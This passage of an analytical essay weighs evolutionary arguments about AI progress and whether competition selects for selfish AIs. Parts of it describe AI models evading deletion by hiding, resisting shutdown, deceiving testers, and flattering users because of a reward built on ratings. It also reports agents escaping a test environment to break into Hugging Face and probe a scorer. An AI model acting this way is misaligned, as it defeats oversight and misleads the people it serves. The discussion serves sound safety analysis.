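| A generation of selection is worth 1,000 brain updates | 126 |

The result depends little on the length of a generation and heavily on the other assumptions, but only an extreme change to those would eliminate culture's lead.

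The same calculation gives an odd result for the great tits of Wytham Woods. If a tit lives for two years and its brain also makes two updates a second, it makes 126 million updates. If one part in 10,000 lasted, the tits' culture would be 12,600 times faster than their genetic evolution. The tits do have customs that outlive individual birds, but they haven't had anything like an industrial revolution.

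The tits probably pass on a much smaller share, but how long a custom lasts also matters. If each generation adds 100 units of knowledge and loses a tenth of everything it inherited, the total stops growing at 1,000 units, because by then the loss equals the addition. If only a hundredth is lost, the total can reach 10,000, and with no loss it grows without limit. Pope's one part in 10,000 is what enters a persistent stock, so his calculation assumes that hardly anything is lost afterwards.

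Pope then argues that AI development has no comparable waste to eliminate. Developers often train a new model from scratch, but each leading model uses much more computation than the one before. If each uses five times as much as the last, all the earlier models together used only a quarter as much as the newest. Even if developers could reuse all of that earlier computation perfectly, they would gain only 25%, far less than a factor of 100,000.

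For AI to make a jump with the same cause as the human one, Pope says, a developer would have to do three things:

1. Deliberately create an obvious inner optimiser whose own training objective makes no mention of human values. (He means a learning process like the brain's, not the values a person ends up with.)
2. Give it billions of times as much optimisation power as the outer optimiser has.
3. Let it run freely, with no supervision, limits or intervention from the outer optimiser.

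He thinks no sane developer would do this, even one who cared only about capability, because it would waste so much computation.

Pope doesn't rule out very fast progress. AIs might contribute to AI research, and progress might speed up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. They might also gather their own training data, for instance by running a rapid series of biology experiments. He expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture, and easier to study beforehand. He also expects most alignment methods to keep working. He compared eight of them with eleven recent advances in capability, and expected that some pairs would need adjustment but none would clash disastrously.

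### What culture changed

Pope's essay won first prize in a 2023 Open Philanthropy contest, and critics soon replied. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, disputed its biology. Many animals pass on more than genes. Their young imitate their parents, inherit useful microbes, respond to hormones before birth and grow up among structures such as beaver dams. In parts of the monkey cortex, about 10% of neurons fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another do the same thing. Kulveit argues that animals therefore had ways to pass on learning long before humans did, and he asks why they didn't do more of it if the advantage would have been so large.

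One reader answered that these channels are much weaker than speech. A beaver that grows up beside a dam doesn't inherit a better method of building dams, and copying a movement doesn't teach an animal why it works. The reader suggested that Pope could say that animals don't improve on what earlier generations learned. The great tits fit this claim fairly well, since each bird had to combine the moves of the two-step puzzle for itself.

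With this change, the explanation needs more than a way of passing on knowledge. Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have been the start of cultural evolution as a separate search process. Like a disease, a story or technique spreads if each person who has it passes it on to more than one other person on average. Once enough stories and techniques could spread this way, people could try variants across many brains and keep good ones long after their inventors died. This search might then have found fire, symbolic language and trade.

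Kulveit also imagines a world in which exactly repeating the right 128 bits lets a person cast a spell that raises fitness by 50%. People there could pass on far more than 128 bits and still get no benefit until somebody found the right ones. Progress would then be sudden even though the amount one generation could teach the next hadn't changed.

Stone tools give Kulveit some support. By Pope's estimate, one generation of culture does as much as 100,000 generations of selection, or two million years' worth. Yet early humans, who presumably learned to make hand axes from one another, barely changed the design for over a million years. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Pope can say that very little learning accumulated in the early period, but he then has to explain why that changed.

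We can't identify the cause by looking at people today. Human children are extremely good at learning from others, but thousands of generations of life with culture may have made them so. Kulveit compares this to chihuahuas, which are much tamer than wolves, but it doesn't follow that tameness set their ancestors apart from other wolves.

### Does an explained jump still count as evidence?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected to Pope's claim that if we understand what caused the human jump, and that cause is absent from AI development, we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI. Mowshowitz thought this standard would rule out most arguments from historical precedent, since the causes always differ somewhat. He also imagined a world in which civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and people had consciously tried to spread their genes.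 He argued that people in that world would surely worry less about AI, so our own history must be some evidence about it.

Pope replied that Soares's argument works only if the human jump was likely given a general tendency towards such jumps and unlikely without one. Pope thinks the jump was nearly certain either way, because evolution had been throwing away so much learning.

Suppose you initially think there is a 20% chance that the general tendency exists. On Soares's view, the chance of a human jump might be 90% if it exists and 10% if it doesn't. Learning that the jump happened raises your estimate to 69%. On Pope's view, the chance of a jump is 90% in both cases, so your estimate stays at 20%. If you think Soares and Pope are equally likely to be right, the chance of a jump without the tendency averages 50%, and your estimate rises to 31%.

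Pope's conclusion therefore depends on how sure we are of his explanation, which Kulveit disputes. Mowshowitz conceded that if the human jump was close to inevitable, we should discuss the causes that made it so instead of citing the jump. Pope said that Mowshowitz's gradual world was close to impossible and would contradict nearly all his own models of how optimisation works.

Mowshowitz also found the three conditions too strict. He argued that a developer could create an inner optimiser by accident, that the optimiser might not need billions of times as much power, and that supervision could fail even if somebody attempted it. Pope answered that the conditions describe only a jump with the same cause as the human one, and that AI could go wrong for other reasons.

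They also disagreed about whether the fast progress that Pope allows for would count as a sharp left turn. Mowshowitz thought that AIs helping to train other AIs closely resembles people teaching their children, and that it could lead to vastly superhuman systems within a few years, which he considered sharp enough. Pope replied that a sharp left turn also requires a sudden increase in generality and the failure of existing alignment methods. Mowshowitz expects those methods to fail on much more capable systems, and he gave little weight to tests on models of roughly equal ability.

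### Fast learning that lasts

When Pope published his essay, most language models answered straight away and forgot each conversation afterwards. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) suggests asking how much "slack" a system has, meaning how far an inner learning process can go before the outer one corrects it. A model that is rated on each answer has little slack, while an AI that chooses its own training data and changes how it learns could have a great deal. One reader doubted that this would settle the argument, because evidence of a lot of slack might persuade people on Pope's side, but evidence of little slack wouldn't reassure people on Soares's side, who doubt that humanity can or will make good use of it.

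Long chains of reasoning let a model take more steps between corrections. If a model writes 50,000 tokens before it gets a score, it takes 50,000 steps, about 1/25,000 as many as a human brain takes in one generation as Pope counts it. Reinforcement learning stores some of what worked in the weights, but ordinary use doesn't change them.

Memory between sessions is closer to culture. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues let models keep notes from one problem to the next. One task was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o found a short program that could solve the puzzles, saved it in its notes and kept using it. Its success rate rose from about 10% to 99%, with no change to its weights.

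This is a small example of what Pope's explanation requires, because what the model learned on one problem survived and helped with the next. A computer can also copy notes exactly, so an AI needn't lose a tenth of its knowledge in each generation. But a single trick could solve this puzzle. Smaller models benefited much less from keeping notes, partly because they produced fewer good solutions to save. Mistakes can persist in the notes as easily as discoveries. The experiment doesn't show whether models could build on one another's notes for years, as scientists do with papers.

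AI-assisted research also produces gains that last, since better training code can be used for every later model. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training time is a small example. The evidence on whether AI makes programmers faster is mixed. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 and found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. In February 2026, METR reported that those who returned for a second study were about 18% faster with AI, though the margin of error included no benefit. Some had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the true benefit may have been larger. Neither study measured whether AI research was speeding itself up.

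A simple calculation shows how such a speed-up could become sudden. Suppose AI does a share $s$ of the research in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then goes $1/(1-s)$ times as fast. Automating half of it doubles the speed, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. Most of the gain comes when AI takes over the last tasks that people still do. Experiments that need weeks on a large computer cluster would limit the gain, because automating the researchers doesn't make the computers faster.

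A hundredfold increase is far smaller than Pope's 100,000, so he could fairly call it a different kind of event. But it would still fit ten years of research into about five weeks. A jump much smaller than the one in human history could therefore leave people very little time to respond, which is Mowshowitz's main worry.

### Sorting the arguments

In an earlier essay, Ho collected the evolutionary arguments about the speed of AI progress and sorted them into three levels of analysis. The outer algorithm is the process that searches for an intelligent system, such as natural selection or human researchers. The inner algorithm is what that search finds, such as the learning algorithm of the human brain. The effects are what happens in the world as a result. These levels are three ways of describing one history, so they don't match up one to one with individuals, populations, lineages and cultures.

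Comparisons between the size of a neural network and the number of neurons in a brain concern the inner algorithm. They have obvious limits, since an African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes an argument about the outer algorithm. He thinks evolution wasn't selecting for the abilities behind human technology until quite recently, so progress looked sudden when the selection pressure changed. Developers have been trying to make AI useful all along, so he expects AI to progress more steadily.

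The gap between humans and chimpanzees is an effect, and concluding from it that the brain's inner algorithm improved just as suddenly requires separate evidence. Pope explains the same gap without any sudden improvement in the brain. Ho's categories make it easier to notice when that evidence is missing, but they have no separate place for culture, which he puts partly under the outer algorithm and partly under effects. Pope and Kulveit both consider culture decisive but disagree about how it works.

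Whether an effect looks sudden also depends on what we measure. Ho calls AI progress discontinuous if it far exceeds what we would have expected from past trends. For the world economy, he borrows Christiano's test, which counts progress as continuous if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. But an AI could transform research long before it had much effect on output.

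Ho's example is electric light. The efficiency of lamps overall has climbed fairly steadily since the 19th century. LEDs appeared in the 1960s, and their efficiency rose sharply from the 1990s. Someone who tracked only LEDs would have seen a sudden leap, even though the best lamp available continued the old trend.

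## Do populations and lineages of AI models evolve by natural selection?

Gradient descent changes a single model. Companies, customers and hobbyists then decide which models stay in use and which become the basis for new ones, and this sorting could be a kind of natural selection. Richard Lewontin wrote in 1970 that natural selection requires individuals to vary, offspring to resemble their parents, and some variants to leave more offspring than others.

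The conditions for natural selection don't mention genes, so AI models could meet them. But a trait can spread without being selected for. Suppose the richest AI company gives its models long names, and developers copy those models most because the company advertises them. Long names then become common, even though they aren't why the models were copied. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives a stricter version of the conditions, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which the trait itself must be part of the reason its carriers leave more descendants.

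### Four kinds of descent

What counts as an individual or a descendant depends on the case.

| Case | The individual | Its descendant | What the descendant inherits | What decides which ones spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer keeps or drops models | A version of a model | The next version | The training recipe and data, and sometimes the weights | The developer's tests and budget |
| Users choose among products | A product, such as a chatbot | The next release, or a rival's imitation | Features that sold well | Customers, if developers follow their choices |
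| Developers copy and modify an open model | A published set of weights | A modified version | The weights it starts from | Whoever picks a model to build on |
| A new model learns from an old one's outputs | The old model | The new model, which also descends from its own starting weights | Whatever the outputs teach it | Whoever picks the training text |

Models vary in all four cases, and later ones usually resemble earlier ones in some way. Hendrycks counts even a model trained from scratch as inheriting from an earlier one if its developers reuse the earlier model's design, data or training tasks. But no weights pass between models in that case, so the recipe has descendants rather than the model.

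Differences in reproduction are harder to establish, because a model can be popular without having descendants. A company may run thousands of copies of one model, but the copies are identical, so selection has no variation to act on. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, restored it for paying customers after many complained, and finally retired it there in February 2026. The complaints kept GPT-4o in use for another six months, but staying in use longer does not count as reproducing. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer in response to feedback. If this made it more like GPT-4o, the similarity came from engineers responding to customers, not from GPT-4o reproducing.

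### Family trees of shared models

Open models have the clearest lineages, because anyone can download their weights and fine-tune them (train them further on a narrower set of examples). *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a model tree as a pre-trained model and its descendants, each of which started from the weights of exactly one parent.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces the family links that developers recorded among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. One family tree starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and has 147 members. The original model has 18 children. Five are fine-tuned versions, and the other 13 store the weights less precisely to save memory. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children of their own. Some other trees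 are nearly 40 generations deep.

Models therefore differ greatly in how many descendants they leave. To study inheritance, the team compared the models' metadata, such as their licence, languages and task. Models in the same family had more similar metadata than models picked at random. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more alike than a parent and its child, a pattern that random mutation wouldn't produce.

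Suppose each child of a model has a 60% chance of changing its licence. If every child that changes picks a different licence, a child matches its parent 40% of the time and a given sibling 16% of the time. If they all pick the same new licence, siblings match 52% of the time. Laufer and colleagues infer that changes are frequent and tend to go in the same direction. Record-keeping may explain part of the likeness between siblings, since a fine-tuned model's labels include its parent's name, which siblings share. However, the team found similar patterns in the models' written documentation.

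Across 320,065 links between parent and child models, 15% of the children had a different licence from their parent. About 84% of these changes followed a single order, broadly from restrictive and commercial licences to more open ones. The listed task changed in 23% of cases, also in a rough order, from basic text and speech processing towards classification and reinforcement learning. The team compares this order to the stages of training a single model, but only as a hypothesis, and notes that biologists have largely rejected recapitulation, the idea that an organism's development repeats its evolutionary history.

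The drift towards open licences is a difference between children and their own parents, so it belongs in the second term of the Price equation rather than in the covariance, which measures selection. Suppose one model has a commercial licence and 80 children, and another has an open licence and 20 children. If half of the first model's children switch to an open licence, 60 of the 100 children will have one. The share of open licences rises from 50% to 60%, even though the model with the commercial licence had four times as many children. Selection alone would have cut the share to 20%, and the switches added 40 percentage points. To find selection for open licences, researchers would have to show that an open licence leads other developers to build on a model more often.

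Metadata are also a poor substitute for genes. A developer can change a model's licence by editing a line of text, without changing what the model does. Many family links are missing from the records, and researchers can't always recover them from the weights. In *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025), researchers tried to detect which image models descended from which. When they fine-tuned sibling models with different settings, the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false links, fell as low as zero.

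### Traits passed on in generated text

A model can also pass on a trait without passing on any weights. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the method described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and then have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tune a student model on the numbers. The student sometimes becomes fond of cats too, even though the numbers never mention them.

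In one of Cloud's experiments, the share of a student model's answers naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to about 60%. Researchers have found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in smaller open models from Alibaba and Google.

Because numbers are unusual training text, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested ordinary language in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase text without changing the meaning. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it. A developer who checks the content of generated text could therefore miss a trait that the text passes on.

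Cloud and colleagues found that the trait usually passed only between models that had started from the same or very similar weights. So a student usually needs a shared ancestry with its teacher as well as the teacher's text. A great tit, by contrast, can learn to open a box by watching any other tit.

Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the effect may be weak or absent when a developer trains all of a model's weights. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, which makes the results for its models harder to explain.

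These experiments provide evidence of inheritance, but they don't test differences in reproduction. The researchers chose the teachers and decided how many students each would have.

### Why competition might favour selfish AIs

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that all three conditions will hold for advanced AIs, with dangerous results. His argument runs roughly as follows:

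1. There will be many AIs, and they will differ. One company may tell its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught.
2. New AIs will resemble successful older ones, because developers and other AIs will copy, adapt and imitate them.
3. Some AIs will spread more than others. Being useful helps an AI spread, but so does seeming useful, being hard to switch off or gaining influence.
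4. Natural selection will therefore act on AIs, and it will be stronger where competition is stronger.
5. Companies that hand decisions to AIs and check them less will outcompete more careful ones. An AI with weaker limits has more options, so it will generally do better than one with strict limits.
6. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Animals may help those that can return the favour, their relatives, or members of their own group. But AIs aren't related to us, and very capable ones would gain little from our help.
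7. The most influential AIs will therefore probably be selfish, even if some developers build kind ones.

Hendrycks expects AIs to evolve quickly by natural selection, because millions of generations of AIs could pass in a human lifetime. The deepest family trees of models on Hugging Face have about 40 generations, over a few years.

He cites the change from programs like IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to neural networks as evidence that competition erodes safety. People could inspect Deep Blue's rules, whereas neural networks can do far more but are much harder to understand. Developers did give up transparency for performance, but this doesn't show that AIs spread by serving themselves at people's expense.

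Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends anything. An AI that does a job so well that a company lays off its staff therefore counts as selfish. This broad definition makes the conclusion that selection favours selfish AIs easier to accept but less alarming, since it also covers washing machines that replaced laundry workers. Hendrycks needs further evidence to conclude that competition will favour AIs that deceive people or resist being switched off.

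### Breeding or blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. But dog breeding meets them too, and it has often produced meek and obedient animals. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in the broad sense to argue that it will act on AIs, then in the narrower sense of blind selection in the wild to predict that the AIs will be selfish.

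Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, current AIs are domesticated, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making copies of itself. Domesticated AIs aren't necessarily safe. An army could select AIs for how well they kill, much as some breeders have selected dogs for fighting.

They also use Godfrey-Smith's idea that selection can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, the changes are small and unplanned, each individual inherits from only a few parents, and nobody chooses which ones will breed. AI developers, by contrast, make large planned changes and borrow ideas from one another. The Hugging Face trees only partly fit this description of AI development, because developers' changes often go in the same direction but most fine-tuned models have a single recorded parent.

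Hendrycks had already rejected the distinction between artificial and natural selection in an appendix. He argues that developers choose what keeps them competitive, which may not be what they would choose freely. He therefore regards nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection. He adds that a developer who removes selfish traits may lose out to one who doesn't, and that people may come to depend on an AI too much to withdraw it.

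Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also favour safety. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, governments regulate it and failures are expensive. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 led to costly legal settlements, which contributed to its bankruptcy.

This shows that competition needn't favour dangerous products, but buyers and regulators have to notice the danger. Plane crashes are widely reported, whereas a customer may never find out that an AI's advice was flattering but wrong. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has many more uses than aircraft and that its workings are more opaque, which makes it harder to regulate, but they don't think either difference would lead people to select for selfishness.

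An AI that understood which traits its developers were selecting for might pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so selection doesn't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair reply about a scheming AI, but a model could also pass because the tests have gaps, without any wish to deceive. A developer that tests models only in chats will keep a model that behaves well in chats and badly in longer tasks, as an Anthropic model did after its safety training.

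### When selfishness would follow

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one scenario, which they call "going feral". If AIs copied themselves without human supervision, passed on their differences, and competed for computing power and money over many generations, blind selection would be likely to produce AIs that seek dominance and resist being switched off. Most computer viruses don't meet these conditions, because they copy themselves without varying. AIs that escaped human control might plan their own successors. Selection still wouldn't be blind in that case, though people could have other reasons to worry.

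The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels draw a similar distinction in a 2026 paper (abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*). In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, while in their "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in open environments without human control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

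Partial control of AIs can itself act as selection, which is one reason to want complete control. Boudry writes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the pests that best evade our efforts to destroy them are the ones that go on to breed. Suppose 1,000 AIs are copying themselves without permission, and ten of them have an inherited tendency to hide. A clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary ones but only half of those that hide, leaving about ten ordinary AIs and five that hide. If the survivors multiply back to 1,000 in the same proportions, a second clean-up leaves about seven ordinary AIs and 168 that hide. The share that hides has risen from 1% to 96% in two rounds. But this happens only if the survivors can reproduce by themselves. If developers make every new copy, an AI doesn't gain descendants just by escaping deletion.

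In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) note that Boudry agrees with them about the danger of uncontrolled evolution but disagrees about how close it is. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that people who apply this principle tend to ignore the benefits of a new technology. He nevertheless endorses the three scientists' proposal to ban the release of AI agents that can replicate themselves.

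Müller and colleagues also argue that people will have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour, because nobody will understand their inner workings. Boudry replies that dog breeders worked this way for thousands of years. The comparison supports his claim that AIs can be domesticated without being understood, but it doesn't show that developers will notice every dangerous trait.

One of Boudry's readers thought the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had already collapsed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which the reader saw as a form of self-preservation and replication. METR, which investigated, reported in August that the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked. The incident shows that agents can escape supervision, at least for a while. Natural selection would also require some agents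 to leave more descendants than others because of a trait they passed on. METR described agents working together on one attack, not lineages competing over generations.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have measurable thresholds for deciding when an AI deployment can evolve. They would examine the whole system around a model, not just the model. That seems sensible, since the same weights could sit unused on a disk or run in a system that makes modified copies of itself.

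### Which models spread, and what training puts into them

We cannot learn what gradient descent puts into a model just by finding out which models spread. Suppose half of all users have a blunt chatbot and half have a flattering one, and a year later 80% use the flattering one. People now receive more flattery on average, although neither model's weights have changed. To explain why the second chatbot flatters people, we would have to look at how its developer trained it.

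In the cat experiments, gradient descent gave a student model its teacher's preference for cats, but this doesn't show whether models that like cats will become more common. That depends on whether developers and customers choose them.

Hendrycks does not separate selection among models from the training of a single model when he discusses AIs that only seem useful. He argues that customers may adopt such an AI more often, which is selection among models. In the same passage, he argues that during training people may reward answers that fit their mistaken beliefs, which changes the weights of one model. Both could increase flattery, but they require different evidence and remedies. A better reward might stop training from encouraging flattery, but customers could still prefer a rival model that flatters them.

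Boudry and the three scientists shift levels in a similar way. By Boudry's account, the scientists replied that deception is already emerging from training. That would show that gradient descent can produce a deceptive model, but not that deceptive models will spread more than honest ones. Boudry reasons in the opposite direction. He argues that a language model in use gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because its future copies don't depend on doing so, and that its deception is therefore only apparent. But training could still have rewarded the model for misleading people, and it might then go on doing so whether or not this led to more copies.

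A company can also link the two processes by training a model on its customers' ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was so flattering that many users complained. OpenAI said that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably contributed to the problem. It restored an earlier version of the model within days.
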